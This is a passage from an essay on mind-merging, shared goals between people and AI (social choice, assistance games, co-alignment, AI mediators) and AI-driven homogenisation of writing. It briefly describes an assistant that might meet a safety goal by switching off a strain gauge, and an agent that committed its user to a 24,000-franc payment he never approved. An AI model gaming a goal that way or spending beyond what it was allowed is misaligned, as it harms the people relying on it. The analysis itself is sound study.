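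Merging two people poses a further difficulty. BT's brain had worked as one for more than twenty years before the operation, so its halves could already interpret each other's signals, which two adults' brains have never had to do. The number of fibres is also not enough to predict whether two brains would become one mind. People born without a corpus callosum often show none of the usual split-brain problems, presumably because their brains developed other routes as they grew. A thin link might therefore be enough for brains that developed with it, while a much thicker one might do little for two adult brains that were only recently connected.

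### Two brains that grew together

Egnor answered Koch by pointing out that two naturally joined brains already exist. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins with a bridge between their thalami, parts of the brain that pass signals from the senses to the cortex. According to *When Two Become One*, by Hazem Zohny and Julian Savulescu, each twin can report what the other's eyes see and tell where someone has touched the other's body. Krista dislikes some foods even when Tatiana is the one eating them. Each can move some of the other's limbs, and they say they can talk to each other silently.

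These reports are more relevant to shared experience than anything a split-brain patient can do, but very little of the evidence comes from peer-reviewed experiments. Zohny and Savulescu rely on a 2011 magazine article for the basic facts and on a 2020 philosophy paper for the argument that the twins share experiences. As far as they know, nobody has tested the twins' silent conversations. A simple test would be to show Krista a random number while Tatiana wore headphones and a blindfold, then ask Tatiana what it was.

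Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the twins share one taste or each have their own, because their answers would be the same either way. A signal from Krista's tongue may reach both girls' brains and produce two unpleasant tastes, just as one bell produces two experiences of ringing in two listeners. Or it may produce a single taste that belongs to both girls. Roelofs could accept the second description, but the exclusion rule would forbid it.

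They clearly haven't become one person, since they have different tastes in food and talk to each other. On Koch's view, they would be below the threshold, at the stage where he is still Christof but sees what Egnor sees. Their case suggests that two minds can have extensive sensory connections and remain two, at least if they have had them since before birth.

### Comparing the links

No device built so far provides nearly as much connection as the twins have. In BrainNet's Tetris-like game, two senders each voted twice on what to do with a block. Each vote carried at most one bit, so together they sent at most four bits per block, which they could have done by pressing a button.

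Speech implants are much faster. Zohny and Savulescu cite two 2023 studies in which implants turned brain signals into sentences at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. In the table, each word counts as ten bits, and each fibre of the corpus callosum counts as one bit a second. Both figures are rough guesses, so only very large differences are meaningful.

| Link | Direction | Bits per second |
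|---|---|---|
| The two halves of a fully split brain, by Pinto's estimate | Both | Perhaps 1 |
| Speech implants in 2023 | Brain to machine | 10 to 13 |
| Conversation at 150 words a minute | Both, in turn | 25 |
| Intact corpus callosum | Both | 200 million |

Pinto's estimate comes from Neuroscience News' *Split Brain Does Not Lead to Split Consciousness*, and the last row relies on the figure of about 200 million fibres from *Qualitative and quantitative analysis of the callosal projections*. Implants have improved since 2023, but even one a thousand times faster would carry less than a ten-thousandth of the table's estimate for the corpus callosum. If only one fibre in twenty survived BT's operation, he would still have about ten million.

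Joining people to AI would take more than the faster channel that Musk hopes will do it. When you watch a film, your eyes take in far more information each second than you could get from talking to its director, but you don't merge with the director, because the film doesn't respond to you. Both theories require influence to run both ways and to reach deep into each system, but the implants in the table only send commands or words out.

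Brain scans can also mislead us here, because two strangers watching the same film will show some similar brain activity. Miller's colleagues faced a similar problem when some parts of fully split brains still seemed to be working together. An abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society describes a study of eight patients, two with partial cuts and six with complete ones, who watched a film in the scanner. The researchers wanted to know whether seeing and hearing the same things could make disconnected halves look connected. Anyone who scans two people with brain implants will also have to rule out shared sights and sounds as the reason their brain activity looks connected.

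### What we would look for

Zohny and Savulescu name some of the stages on the way to a full merger. "Connected companions" are an ordinary couple who text and call each other. Their invented patient Sarah and her partner are slightly further along. They wear electrodes that recognise brain patterns for "yes", "no" and "I love you" and play the message in the other's ear in a copy of the sender's voice. A "harmonized pair" can pass some thoughts directly and sometimes share emotions, but each partner keeps a separate identity. A "singular duo" has one psychology, cooperates as closely as the halves of a normal brain, and seems to have a single stream of experience.

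They suggest placing a real couple on this scale by asking how stable the link is, how easily either partner can switch it off, whether the partners think of themselves as one, and whether they need both brains to recall a memory or have a certain experience. The last question is the most useful because it distinguishes depending on each other from merely being in touch. If the electrodes failed, Sarah would stop receiving her partner's messages but would still have her own memories.

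Zohny and Savulescu think speed matters too. If two people merged slowly, each might stay psychologically connected to the resulting mind, while a sudden merger could end both and replace them with somebody new. This view is close to Parfit's view of survival. It doesn't fit well with Koch's threshold, because two people could spend ten years growing together and still disappear the moment one more fibre raised the pair's Φ above their own.

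We could also borrow the tests for split-brain patients and run them in reverse. Bekir and colleagues give each patient a disconnection score, which is the share of correct answers when one half of the brain does the whole task, minus the share when the task requires both halves. For touch, TJ scores $1 - 4/30 \approx 0.87$ and BT scores 0. For a linked couple, we could show "hot" to one partner and "dog" to the other and ask either of them for the whole word. Two strangers in separate rooms would fail, but connected companions with phones would score close to 0. Researchers would therefore need to block every ordinary channel and allow very little time to answer. They would also need to watch for cross-cueing, as Miller's team did by tracking patients' eyes.

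A magnetic pulse would provide evidence that didn't depend on what the couple said. If a pulse to one partner's brain set off the complex activity of a waking brain across both brains, proponents of integrated information theory would have much more reason to count them as one system. If the second brain barely responded, or responded in the same simple way every time, they would look like two coupled systems. Global workspace theorists would probably care more about whether one partner's arithmetic disrupted the other's counting.

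None of these results would prove that a couple shared an experience. Zohny and Savulescu say that a singular duo would only "apparently" have one stream, because one brain might do all the reporting while the other had unreported experiences. Split-brain research already faces this problem with the right half of the brain, which usually can't speak. Still, if a couple passed all these tests, we would have about as much reason to believe in one mind as we have for BT, and considerably more than for any couple alive today.

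### A person and an AI system

No experiment has shown that a person and an AI system shared an experience. Zohny and Savulescu deliberately leave AI out of their discussion, and BrainNet's computers only carried messages between people. An experiment in which a person controls a computer through an implant can show that the computer read the person's intention correctly. Showing that they shared the experience of intending would also require evidence that the computer had experiences.

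Koch thinks that connecting a computer to a brain would be very different from connecting two brains. He told GeekWire that having the computer connected would be like having a search engine in your head. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the machine's parts physically affect one another, and List notes that systems in which information only moves forward can have a Φ of zero. Such a machine could answer the engineer's questions at any speed without adding a second experience for her to share. Global workspace theory gives more reason to think the machine could have experiences, because Claude has a workspace-like structure, but a joint workspace would require both systems to have the same kind of access to the engineer's thoughts and the model's.

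A person and a language model could already pass a version of the "hot dog" test, even if the model felt nothing. If the person saw "hot", the model saw "dog", and they exchanged a line of text, either could give the answer.

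## Whether people and AI systems can have a shared goal

A person and an AI system can pool what they know just by exchanging text, but it is much less clear whether they can share a goal. People use "shared goal" to mean several different things, and an AI system might meet the standard for one of them while falling far short of the others.

Suppose the engineer, her colleague and their AI assistant all say that they want to keep the footbridge safe. They may still have different goals. The engineer may want to prevent injuries, while her colleague may want to protect the city from lawsuits. The assistant may take the goal to be preventing further alarms, which it could do by switching off the strain gauge.

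People can also want the same outcome. If the engineer and a man who lives beside the bridge both want it closed at night, the same event would satisfy both, even if they have never met.

People can make the same movements without acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a case of John Searle's in which people scattered around a park all run to a shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers performing in the park might make exactly the same movements, but unlike the people caught in the rain, they intend to do something together.

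Finally, a group agent can have a goal that its members don't care about. In the encyclopedia's example, the United States funds a graduate student's rocket research to win the space race, but the student wants a career and a family and has no interest in the race. As the discursive dilemma shows, a group can even adopt a conclusion that most of its members reject. So an AI system, like many employees, could be a useful part of a company without sharing the company's goals.

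### Intending to do something together

The philosopher Michael Bratman builds shared intentions out of ordinary ones. On his account, you and a friend share an intention to paint a house if all of these are true:

1. Each of you intends that the two of you paint it.
2. Each of you intends that this happen because of both your intentions, and through plans that fit together.
3. You both know all this, know that the other knows it, and so on.

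The second condition fails if you plan to paint the whole house green and your friend plans to paint it purple. Bratman offers the conditions as sufficient, so a pair that fails one of them might still share an intention in some other way. He also developed the account for small groups in which nobody is in charge. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) includes two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. An assistant that takes instructions is more like a violinist in the orchestra, so even a perfect assistant would not be the kind of partner he mainly had in mind.

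*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) applies a five-part version of Bratman's conditions to AI agents to work out who should pay when one of them causes harm. In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He and the agent were working towards the same outcome, but their plans didn't fit together, because the agent's plan included a payment that he hadn't seen and couldn't make.

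Yao concludes that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of acting with us. They adjust to feedback, break a task into steps and keep track of it, but they don't form the intentions that Bratman requires or have common knowledge with their users. This may be right, but Yao's only support is a 2004 paper, which is weak evidence about systems that now plan and carry out long tasks. Bratman thinks of an intention as a state that leads you to work out the means to your end and to avoid plans that conflict with it. An assistant that keeps to a task, works out the steps and drops a step that clashes with an earlier one does much of this. If an intention is just a state with that role, some assistants may already have intentions. If it also requires experience, or caring how things turn out, nobody knows whether any assistant has one.

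### Owing something to an AI system

*A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) starts from what people owe each other. If Marta and José are walking to the bank together and José stops, Marta can demand an explanation, which a passer-by could not do. José is also at fault if he goes home without her agreement.

Gilbert explains this by saying that the two have a joint commitment. They have openly shown that they are ready to commit together, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. A goal is their collective goal if they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", which roughly means acting together as a single person with that goal would act. She gives a similar account of shared intention in *Shared intention and personal intentions*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people find it implausible that nobody may withdraw alone, since circumstances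 can change. Gilbert does allow for looser arrangements, such as when Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk and talk for as long as it suits them both. Either can stop without asking.

Most people treat work with an AI assistant as an even looser commitment. The engineer can close the window halfway through a task, and hardly anyone would say she had wronged the assistant. If it stops early, she may complain to the manufacturer, as she might about a kettle that stopped early.

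| Condition | What an assistant can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they act together (Bratman) | Keep to a task and plan the steps | Whether it has intentions |
| Their plans fit together (Bratman) | Change its plan when someone points out a conflict | Whether it intends the plans to fit |
| Each acts because of the other's intention (Bratman) | Respond to corrections | Whether it responds to what she intends or only to what she typed |
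| They have common knowledge (Bratman) | State the plan, and state that she knows it | Whether it knows anything, and whether she knows what it is doing |
| Each openly shows readiness to be jointly committed (Gilbert) | Agree to help | Whether its words express any readiness |
| Each owes the other their part (Gilbert) | Explain a failure and apologise | Whether it can owe anything or be owed anything |

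Philosophers haven't settled which account is right, and *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* looks at what stands in the way. The choice matters for AI because what a shared goal guarantees depends on the account. Gilbert says that reaching the bank could be Marta and José's collective goal even if each secretly planned not to get there, because they are jointly committed to it. An AI system could therefore share a collective goal with us, in Gilbert's sense, while working against it. On Bratman's account it could not, because each party must intend the joint activity. Anyone who hopes that shared goals will make AI systems safe needs something closer to Bratman's sense than to Gilbert's.

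### A vote with no winner

Even if the assistant can have goals, the group may not have a single goal. Suppose the group could stop the false alarms in three ways. Option A is to move the gauge, option B is to ignore alarms while the street-sweeper is crossing, and option C is to ask the city for a lighter sweeping machine.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | A | B | C |
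| Colleague | B | C | A |
| Assistant | C | A | B |

Two of the three group members rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so whichever option the group chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

If the group votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, the result depends on the order. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. The option introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the result. If the assistant set it, the group could end up with C, even though both people prefer B to C.

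The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of members, at least two, who each rank them. We might want a rule that meets four conditions:

1. It gives the group a consistent ranking, without cycles, whatever the members' rankings are.
2. If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
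3. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
4. No single member's preferences always become the group's.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all four.

People most often give up the third condition. For example, we could award two points for a first choice and one for a second. Counting only the two people, B gets three points, A gets two and C gets one. But if the colleague moved C from second place to last, A and B would tie, even though neither person had changed which of A and B they preferred. When we count the assistant too, all three options get three points, so the method doesn't choose between them.

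Another way out is to limit the first condition to groups whose members see the options in a similar way. Suppose everyone agreed to arrange the options in a line from A to B to C, and liked each option less the farther it was from their favourite. Majority voting by an odd number of members would then never produce a cycle. The two people's rankings already fit this pattern. If the assistant had ranked the options C, B, A, its ranking would fit too, and B would beat both of the others. Members with opposed tastes can therefore avoid cycles if they agree on how to arrange the options and their rankings fit that arrangement.

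### Adding up strengths of preference

Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, which don't show how much anyone cares. We can measure this with gambles. Suppose the engineer's favourite option, A, scores 10 and her least favourite, C, scores 0. If she would be just as happy with B as with a gamble that gave her a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C, B scores 6.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
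| Engineer | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Colleague | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Assistant | 4 | 0 | 10 |

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about scores like these, which economists call utilities. Suppose that each member's preferences between gambles meet the usual standards of rational choice, and that the group's do too. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Then, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the choice, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

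$$W(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be, and they can decide everything.

| Weight of engineer, colleague, assistant | A | B | C | Group's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 | B |
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 6 | 5.5 | 3.5 | A |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 4.5 | 4 | 6 | C |
| ½, ½, 0 | 5 | 8 | 2 | B |

Equal weights treat people equally only if their scores are on the same scale. The engineer's favourite option has a score of 10, but her choices between gambles can't show whether it matters as much to her as the colleague's favourite matters to him. Doubling all the assistant's scores would have the same effect as doubling its weight. With the other weights equal, the group would then choose C instead of B. The theorem doesn't determine which scale is correct for an AI system, so whoever chooses the scale also chooses how much the system's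 preferences count.

### When members believe different things

Harsanyi's result also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose someone proposes letting the assistant decide when to close the bridge. The engineer wants more closures and is 90 per cent sure that this would bring them. Her colleague wants fewer closures and is 90 per cent sure that it would bring those. Getting the result they want is worth 10 to each of them, getting the opposite costs them 10, and setting up the system costs each of them 1. Each of them expects a gain of

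$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 - 1 = 7,$$

so both vote for it. But whatever the assistant does, one of them gains 10, the other loses 10 and both pay the cost, so together they are 2 worse off. A group agent that gave them equal weight would reject the plan whichever probability it used, although every member supports it.

Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher, called this spurious unanimity. He also showed that, outside special cases, a group whose members differ in both beliefs and values can't always respect their unanimous preferences and still choose as one rational agent would. A group can avoid some of these false agreements by settling the facts before weighing anyone's goals, and AI systems may help it do so.

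In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some information that the others lacked, and each person's share pointed to a different candidate. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. The model didn't know the right answer. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 per cent of these groups, compared with 32.6 per cent of the groups without help. The researchers had told everyone what made a candidate best, so the members shared a goal from the start. The study shows that an AI system can help people with a common goal pool their evidence, but it doesn't show that one can help people whose goals conflict.

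### Whether the assistant should have a vote

In the table of weights, the two people together choose B if the assistant's preferences have no weight. If the assistant's preferences have half the weight, the choice becomes C, which both people like less. Anyone who wants to count the assistant's preferences should explain why the two people should accept that.

The assistant may have information that the two people don't. Perhaps it ranks C first because a lighter sweeping machine would make the bridge last longer. That would be a good reason to listen to it, and they might change their own rankings after hearing it. But they can learn from the assistant without giving it a vote, just as a board can take advice from an accountant who isn't a member.

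An AI system would have a better claim to a vote if it had interests of its own. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) predicts that very advanced systems will ask for rights, including privacy, dignity and continued existence. Such a request would be weak evidence of interests, because a system that has learned from human writing could make it without having any. But if a system did have interests, it would be hard to justify ignoring them because of what the system is made of.

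Even then, it would be hard to decide how much weight to give the system. If every copy had a vote, a company could win any election by running more copies. If all the copies shared one vote, a copy whose work had given it different aims would have almost no say. Companies also shape what their systems prefer, so giving a company's system a vote may amount to giving the company a second one. For now, it seems best to treat the assistant's rankings as advice and not count them as votes. That policy should change if good evidence appears that the assistant has interests.

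### What people would want if they knew more

Conflicts like these may come mostly from ignorance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a very powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. In one of his examples, you ask for box A because you wrongly think it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. Giving you box B would serve your real wish better.

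The system would work out what everyone would want under these conditions and act only where people's wishes agreed strongly enough. Yudkowsky thought blocking an action should require less agreement than approving one. Only people's wishes would count, and the system would carry them out.

The proposal assumes that there is a definite answer to what you would want if you knew more. There may not be one, since someone who reads a lot of philosophy and then fights in a war may end up with different values from someone who does so in the opposite order. The proposal also assumes that a machine could find the answer, and that people's better-informed wishes would agree often enough to be useful. Leibo and colleagues reject the last assumption and argue for AI systems that can work amid lasting disagreement.

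Knowing more also doesn't guarantee consistency, since three perfectly informed people could still have the rankings that produced the cycle. Yudkowsky's system would hold back in such a case, but that can favor one side. If people would still be evenly divided over closing a dangerous bridge, doing nothing leaves it open, as one side wants. Yudkowsky has since said that nobody should try his approach with the first advanced AI system they build.

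### An AI system that is unsure of the goal

In an assistance game, a person and an AI system receive exactly the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues set out the original version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Both players try to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

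$R$ is the reward at each step, given the state of the world $s_t$, the person's action $a^H_t$ and the machine's action $a^R_t$. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. $\theta$ is what the person cares about, which the machine has to learn by watching or asking her.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the engineer wants the bridge closed tonight. Closing it is worth 10 if she does and $-20$ if she doesn't. If the assistant closes the bridge without asking, the expected value is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$. If it asks first, it closes the bridge only when she wants that, and the expected value is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. Asking is better, even though closing the bridge without asking also has a positive expected value. If the assistant were already certain that she wanted the bridge closed, it would gain nothing by asking.

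This design gives the engineer and the assistant the same desired outcome, whether or not the assistant has intentions in Bratman's sense. It assumes that her goals are fairly stable, that her behaviour is a good guide to them, and that her actual goals are among those the assistant considers possible. It is also simplest with one person. If the assistant serves both the engineer and her colleague, it must learn two sets of goals and decide how to weigh them, and Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights.

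### Values that both sides revise

Zeng and colleagues object that assistance games and similar methods rely only on human feedback. They think it unreasonable to expect a superintelligent system to keep to current human values, so they want people and AI systems to develop values together, which they call "super co-alignment". People would supervise the systems from outside, using automated tools to find and correct mistakes, and would make the final decision. Engineers would also try to give the systems a sense of self and empathy, so that the systems care about others without being told to.

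The proposal has separate principles for people and for advanced AI systems, and some for both. People should respect AI systems' privacy, for example, and the systems should be altruistic and keep people safe. Both should respect each other's autonomy and build mutual trust. Zeng and colleagues call this a very early design, to be revised by later generations of people and AI systems. They say it offers no guarantee, and that a failure on either side would mean overall failure.

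They assume that engineers can build real empathy into a machine, which nobody has shown how to do. It is also unclear how people can keep the final decision if AI systems are equal partners in revising the values behind it. If a person and an AI system disagree about how much privacy the system should have, a human veto settles the disagreement, but then the two haven't designed the rule together as equals. Without the veto, they again have to choose weights.

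If both sides may change their values, people and AI systems could also come to agree because the people gave way. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about who adapts to whom. In each of 40 rounds, randomly paired participants described the same abstract shape and then saw their partner's description. The researchers varied how many participants were AI agents.

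| Share of AI agents | Agreement at the end, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | About the same as with 12.5% |

The groups with the fewest and the most agents reached about the same level of agreement, but they settled on different kinds of description. Groups with few agents settled on descriptions like "a sitting rabbit", while groups in which three-quarters of the participants were agents settled on descriptions in terms of triangles and squares. In every group where at least a third of the participants were agents, the people moved towards the agents' way of speaking more than the agents moved towards theirs.

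People can compromise much more easily on how to describe a shape than on a moral belief, so they might hold out longer over values. Engineers can also change how much an agent gives way. When Chen and colleagues told the agents to adopt more of their partners' wording, the groups reached about as much agreement as before, and the agents had less influence on the ideas behind the descriptions. Tests of co-alignment should therefore measure how far each side has moved as well as how closely they agree.

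### AI systems as mediators

AI systems might also help people find a goal they already have in common. An early attempt was the Habermas Machine, which researchers mostly at Google DeepMind described in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. Members can criticise the statement, and the system then revises it.

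*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators, and that the groups ended up less divided. An earlier system had added up strengths of preference, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings because it is doubtful that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and because people could gain by exaggerating theirs. But Arrow's theorem applies to rankings. The Schulze method, which they describe, violates the third of Arrow's conditions and would produce a three-way tie in the footbridge case.

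Newer studies are less encouraging about conflicts of values. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, ran two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide real money between charities. Help from a language model didn't significantly increase agreement. There may have been little room to increase it, because the typical group already scored about 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion.

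The model did affect where the money went. In one version, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less than it did from groups without AI help. The researchers suggest that the model made unusual proposals seem more reasonable by repeating them. They treat this result as exploratory. Participants still preferred having the model, often because they felt it included everyone, although the conversation was no more evenly shared. A group can therefore like a process without noticing that it has changed their decision.

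*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) studies a website where AI agents deliberate in place of their users. An agent interviews its user, writes opinions for them and ranks possible group statements. Users can correct anything their agent writes, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents ever revised one. Opinions were more alike when agents wrote them without first asking their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The agents may have been agreeing with one another more than their users would have.

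Low and colleagues also used AI judges to compare ten ways of producing a group statement. The method whose statements best matched the agents' opinions scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. When the researchers instead told a single model to be specific, its statements scored 3.9 and 2.9 but matched the agents' opinions less well. They tested only ten discussions, but the result is plausible. Everyone at the footbridge can endorse a statement about keeping it safe, but they start to disagree when the statement specifies who will pay for a lighter sweeping machine. A mediator that looks for the widest agreement may find wording everyone accepts without resolving the conflict over outcomes.

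### Whether merging would settle it

Merging might solve two of these problems. A merged mind with one consistent set of beliefs could no longer have two opposite reasons for supporting the bridge-closing plan. A single subject might also compare desires directly, as you can tell whether you are more tired than hungry. If one mind felt both the engineer's fear of an accident and her colleague's irritation at closures, it might discover which was stronger.

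A merged mind would need phenomenal unity to compare two desires by feeling both, since a company that plans as one agent doesn't feel either desire. The comparison also wouldn't work for an AI system that feels nothing, because the strength of its goals would still be whatever number someone had given them. And the stronger desire isn't always the more important one. A smoker's craving for a cigarette can be stronger than her wish to live to eighty, so the merged mind would still have to decide how much each desire should count.

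Cycles can also occur inside one mind. In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May reported asking 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. They seem to have chosen whichever partner was better on most of the three qualities. A mind that inherited the engineer's, the colleague's and the assistant's rankings, and chose whichever option most of those rankings favored, would have the same cycle that the three of them had before.

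The hivemind could break the cycle by giving one ranking more weight, but, like the company and the town, the three would have to settle that weight before they merged. In a broad hivemind, the colleague could still object to the choice, and by Gilbert's account he could demand that the others keep to their agreement. He could do neither in a narrow hivemind, because he would no longer exist as a separate mind.

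## Whether common AI systems make people's ideas and values more alike

AI might make people more alike without joining their minds. Hundreds of millions of people now take advice from a few chatbots, and they could end up with similar opinions for the same reason that readers of one newspaper do. This wouldn't require them to be linked to one another, have a common plan or share experiences.

Suppose a hundred residents use chatbots to help them write to their council about whether to build a library or a swimming pool. Four different things might happen:

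- The models might answer alike, offering everyone much the same draft.
- The residents' writing might become more alike, with the same phrases turning up in letter after letter.
- Their ideas might become more alike, so that most letters propose a library with a café.
- Their values might become more alike, so that residents who used to care most about exercise now care most about quiet study.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true without the next. Letters full of the same phrases can argue for very different buildings, and residents can all propose a café without caring about the same things.

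### Whether the models answer alike

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 26,070 real user prompts that had no single right answer, such as requests to a chatbot for a slogan or a story. They gave 100 of these prompts to more than 70 models, and report on 25 in detail. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, on settings that allow a lot of variation.

To compare the answers, they turned each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The similarity of two answers with embeddings $x$ and $y$ is

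$$\text{sim}(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert y \rVert}.$$

This is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common.

When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two models from the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a self-help page. When the prompt asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

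Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers picked at random from all the prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too easy to exceed, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a style. They compared answers to the same prompt when those answers expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

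| Pairs of answers | Share with a similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| To different prompts | About 0.05% |
| To the same prompt, with different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| To the same prompt, whatever their ideas | 61% |

So a high score often means only that two answers respond to the same request. But the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity, since pairs of answers in general pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, without using embeddings. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90 per cent mentioned a river and only 3 per cent mentioned weaving. These results correct the original description by showing one dominant idea and many rare ones, but they still suggest that the models are not very inventive.

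Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might choose it as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some human answers online but didn't use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The "hivemind" in the title is a figure of speech, since the models answered separately.

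Researchers have compared models' answers to moral questions with people's. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave a standard values questionnaire to ten models and 47 people. The correlation between any two models' answers was between 0.85 and 1, so the models ranked the values in nearly the same order. For pairs of people, it ranged from −0.79, which means nearly opposite rankings, to 0.98. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) scored how varied the values were in the reasons people and models gave for their judgments of moral dilemmas, from 0 if every reason appealed to the same value to 1 if all the values appeared equally often. People scored 0.57 and models 0.46.

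*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) reports that some critics use the term "value homogenisation" for the danger that models will strengthen dominant values and push others aside. Models with a narrow range of values could narrow the range of values people hold, but we have to study people to find out whether they do.

### Whether people's writing becomes more alike

In the best-known experiment, described in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories that drew on AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the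 model but the stories as a whole become less varied.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, remeasured the 293 stories with three other embedding models. The effect appeared with all three, at 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations for writers who saw one AI idea, compared with 0.56 by the published measure. The stories written with AI ideas were also 10 to 17 per cent longer. When Liu and Shu allowed for length in one analysis, the effect fell to 0.21 and was not quite statistically significant. The finding therefore holds up fairly well, though the effect is probably smaller than it first seemed. Because embeddings mix wording with content, we can't tell from these results how much of the similarity was in the prose and how much in the plots.

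AI can also change the cultural style of people's writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects from their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian writers towards Western styles and changed both what they wrote about and how they wrote. AI also sped up the Americans' work more than the Indians'. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Japanese and American participants. AI drafts altered each group's usual style in work emails, most of all when the draft's style didn't match the writer's culture.

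In all these experiments, people wrote with AI text in front of them. It is much harder to tell whether whole communities have started to write alike since ChatGPT appeared. An earlier study by Liu suggested that conservatives' comments in one Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu reanalyzed the same six million comments and found that comment length explained most of the apparent change.

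The measure Liu had used gives longer texts higher similarity scores, whatever their topic. The conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Their similarity scores therefore fell for three years and then levelled off, which appeared as convergence in the analysis. Liu and Shu tested this by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any connection with the forum, the date or the writer's politics. The random comments reproduced 81 per cent of the effect.

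After correcting for answer length, Liu and Shu found no convergence that they could connect with ChatGPT on either of two large technical sites run by Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Similarity by the same measure had jumped after ChatGPT's release, but answers had also grown longer, and similarity also jumped among random answers of matching length.

This is a useful warning about a popular method, but it doesn't prove that AI has had no effect. Some people who once asked technical questions on Stack Exchange now ask a chatbot, so their writing is missing from the data. The study also didn't separate comments written with a chatbot's help from those written without it, so a change among a minority of writers could be hidden in the total.

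### Whether people's ideas become more alike

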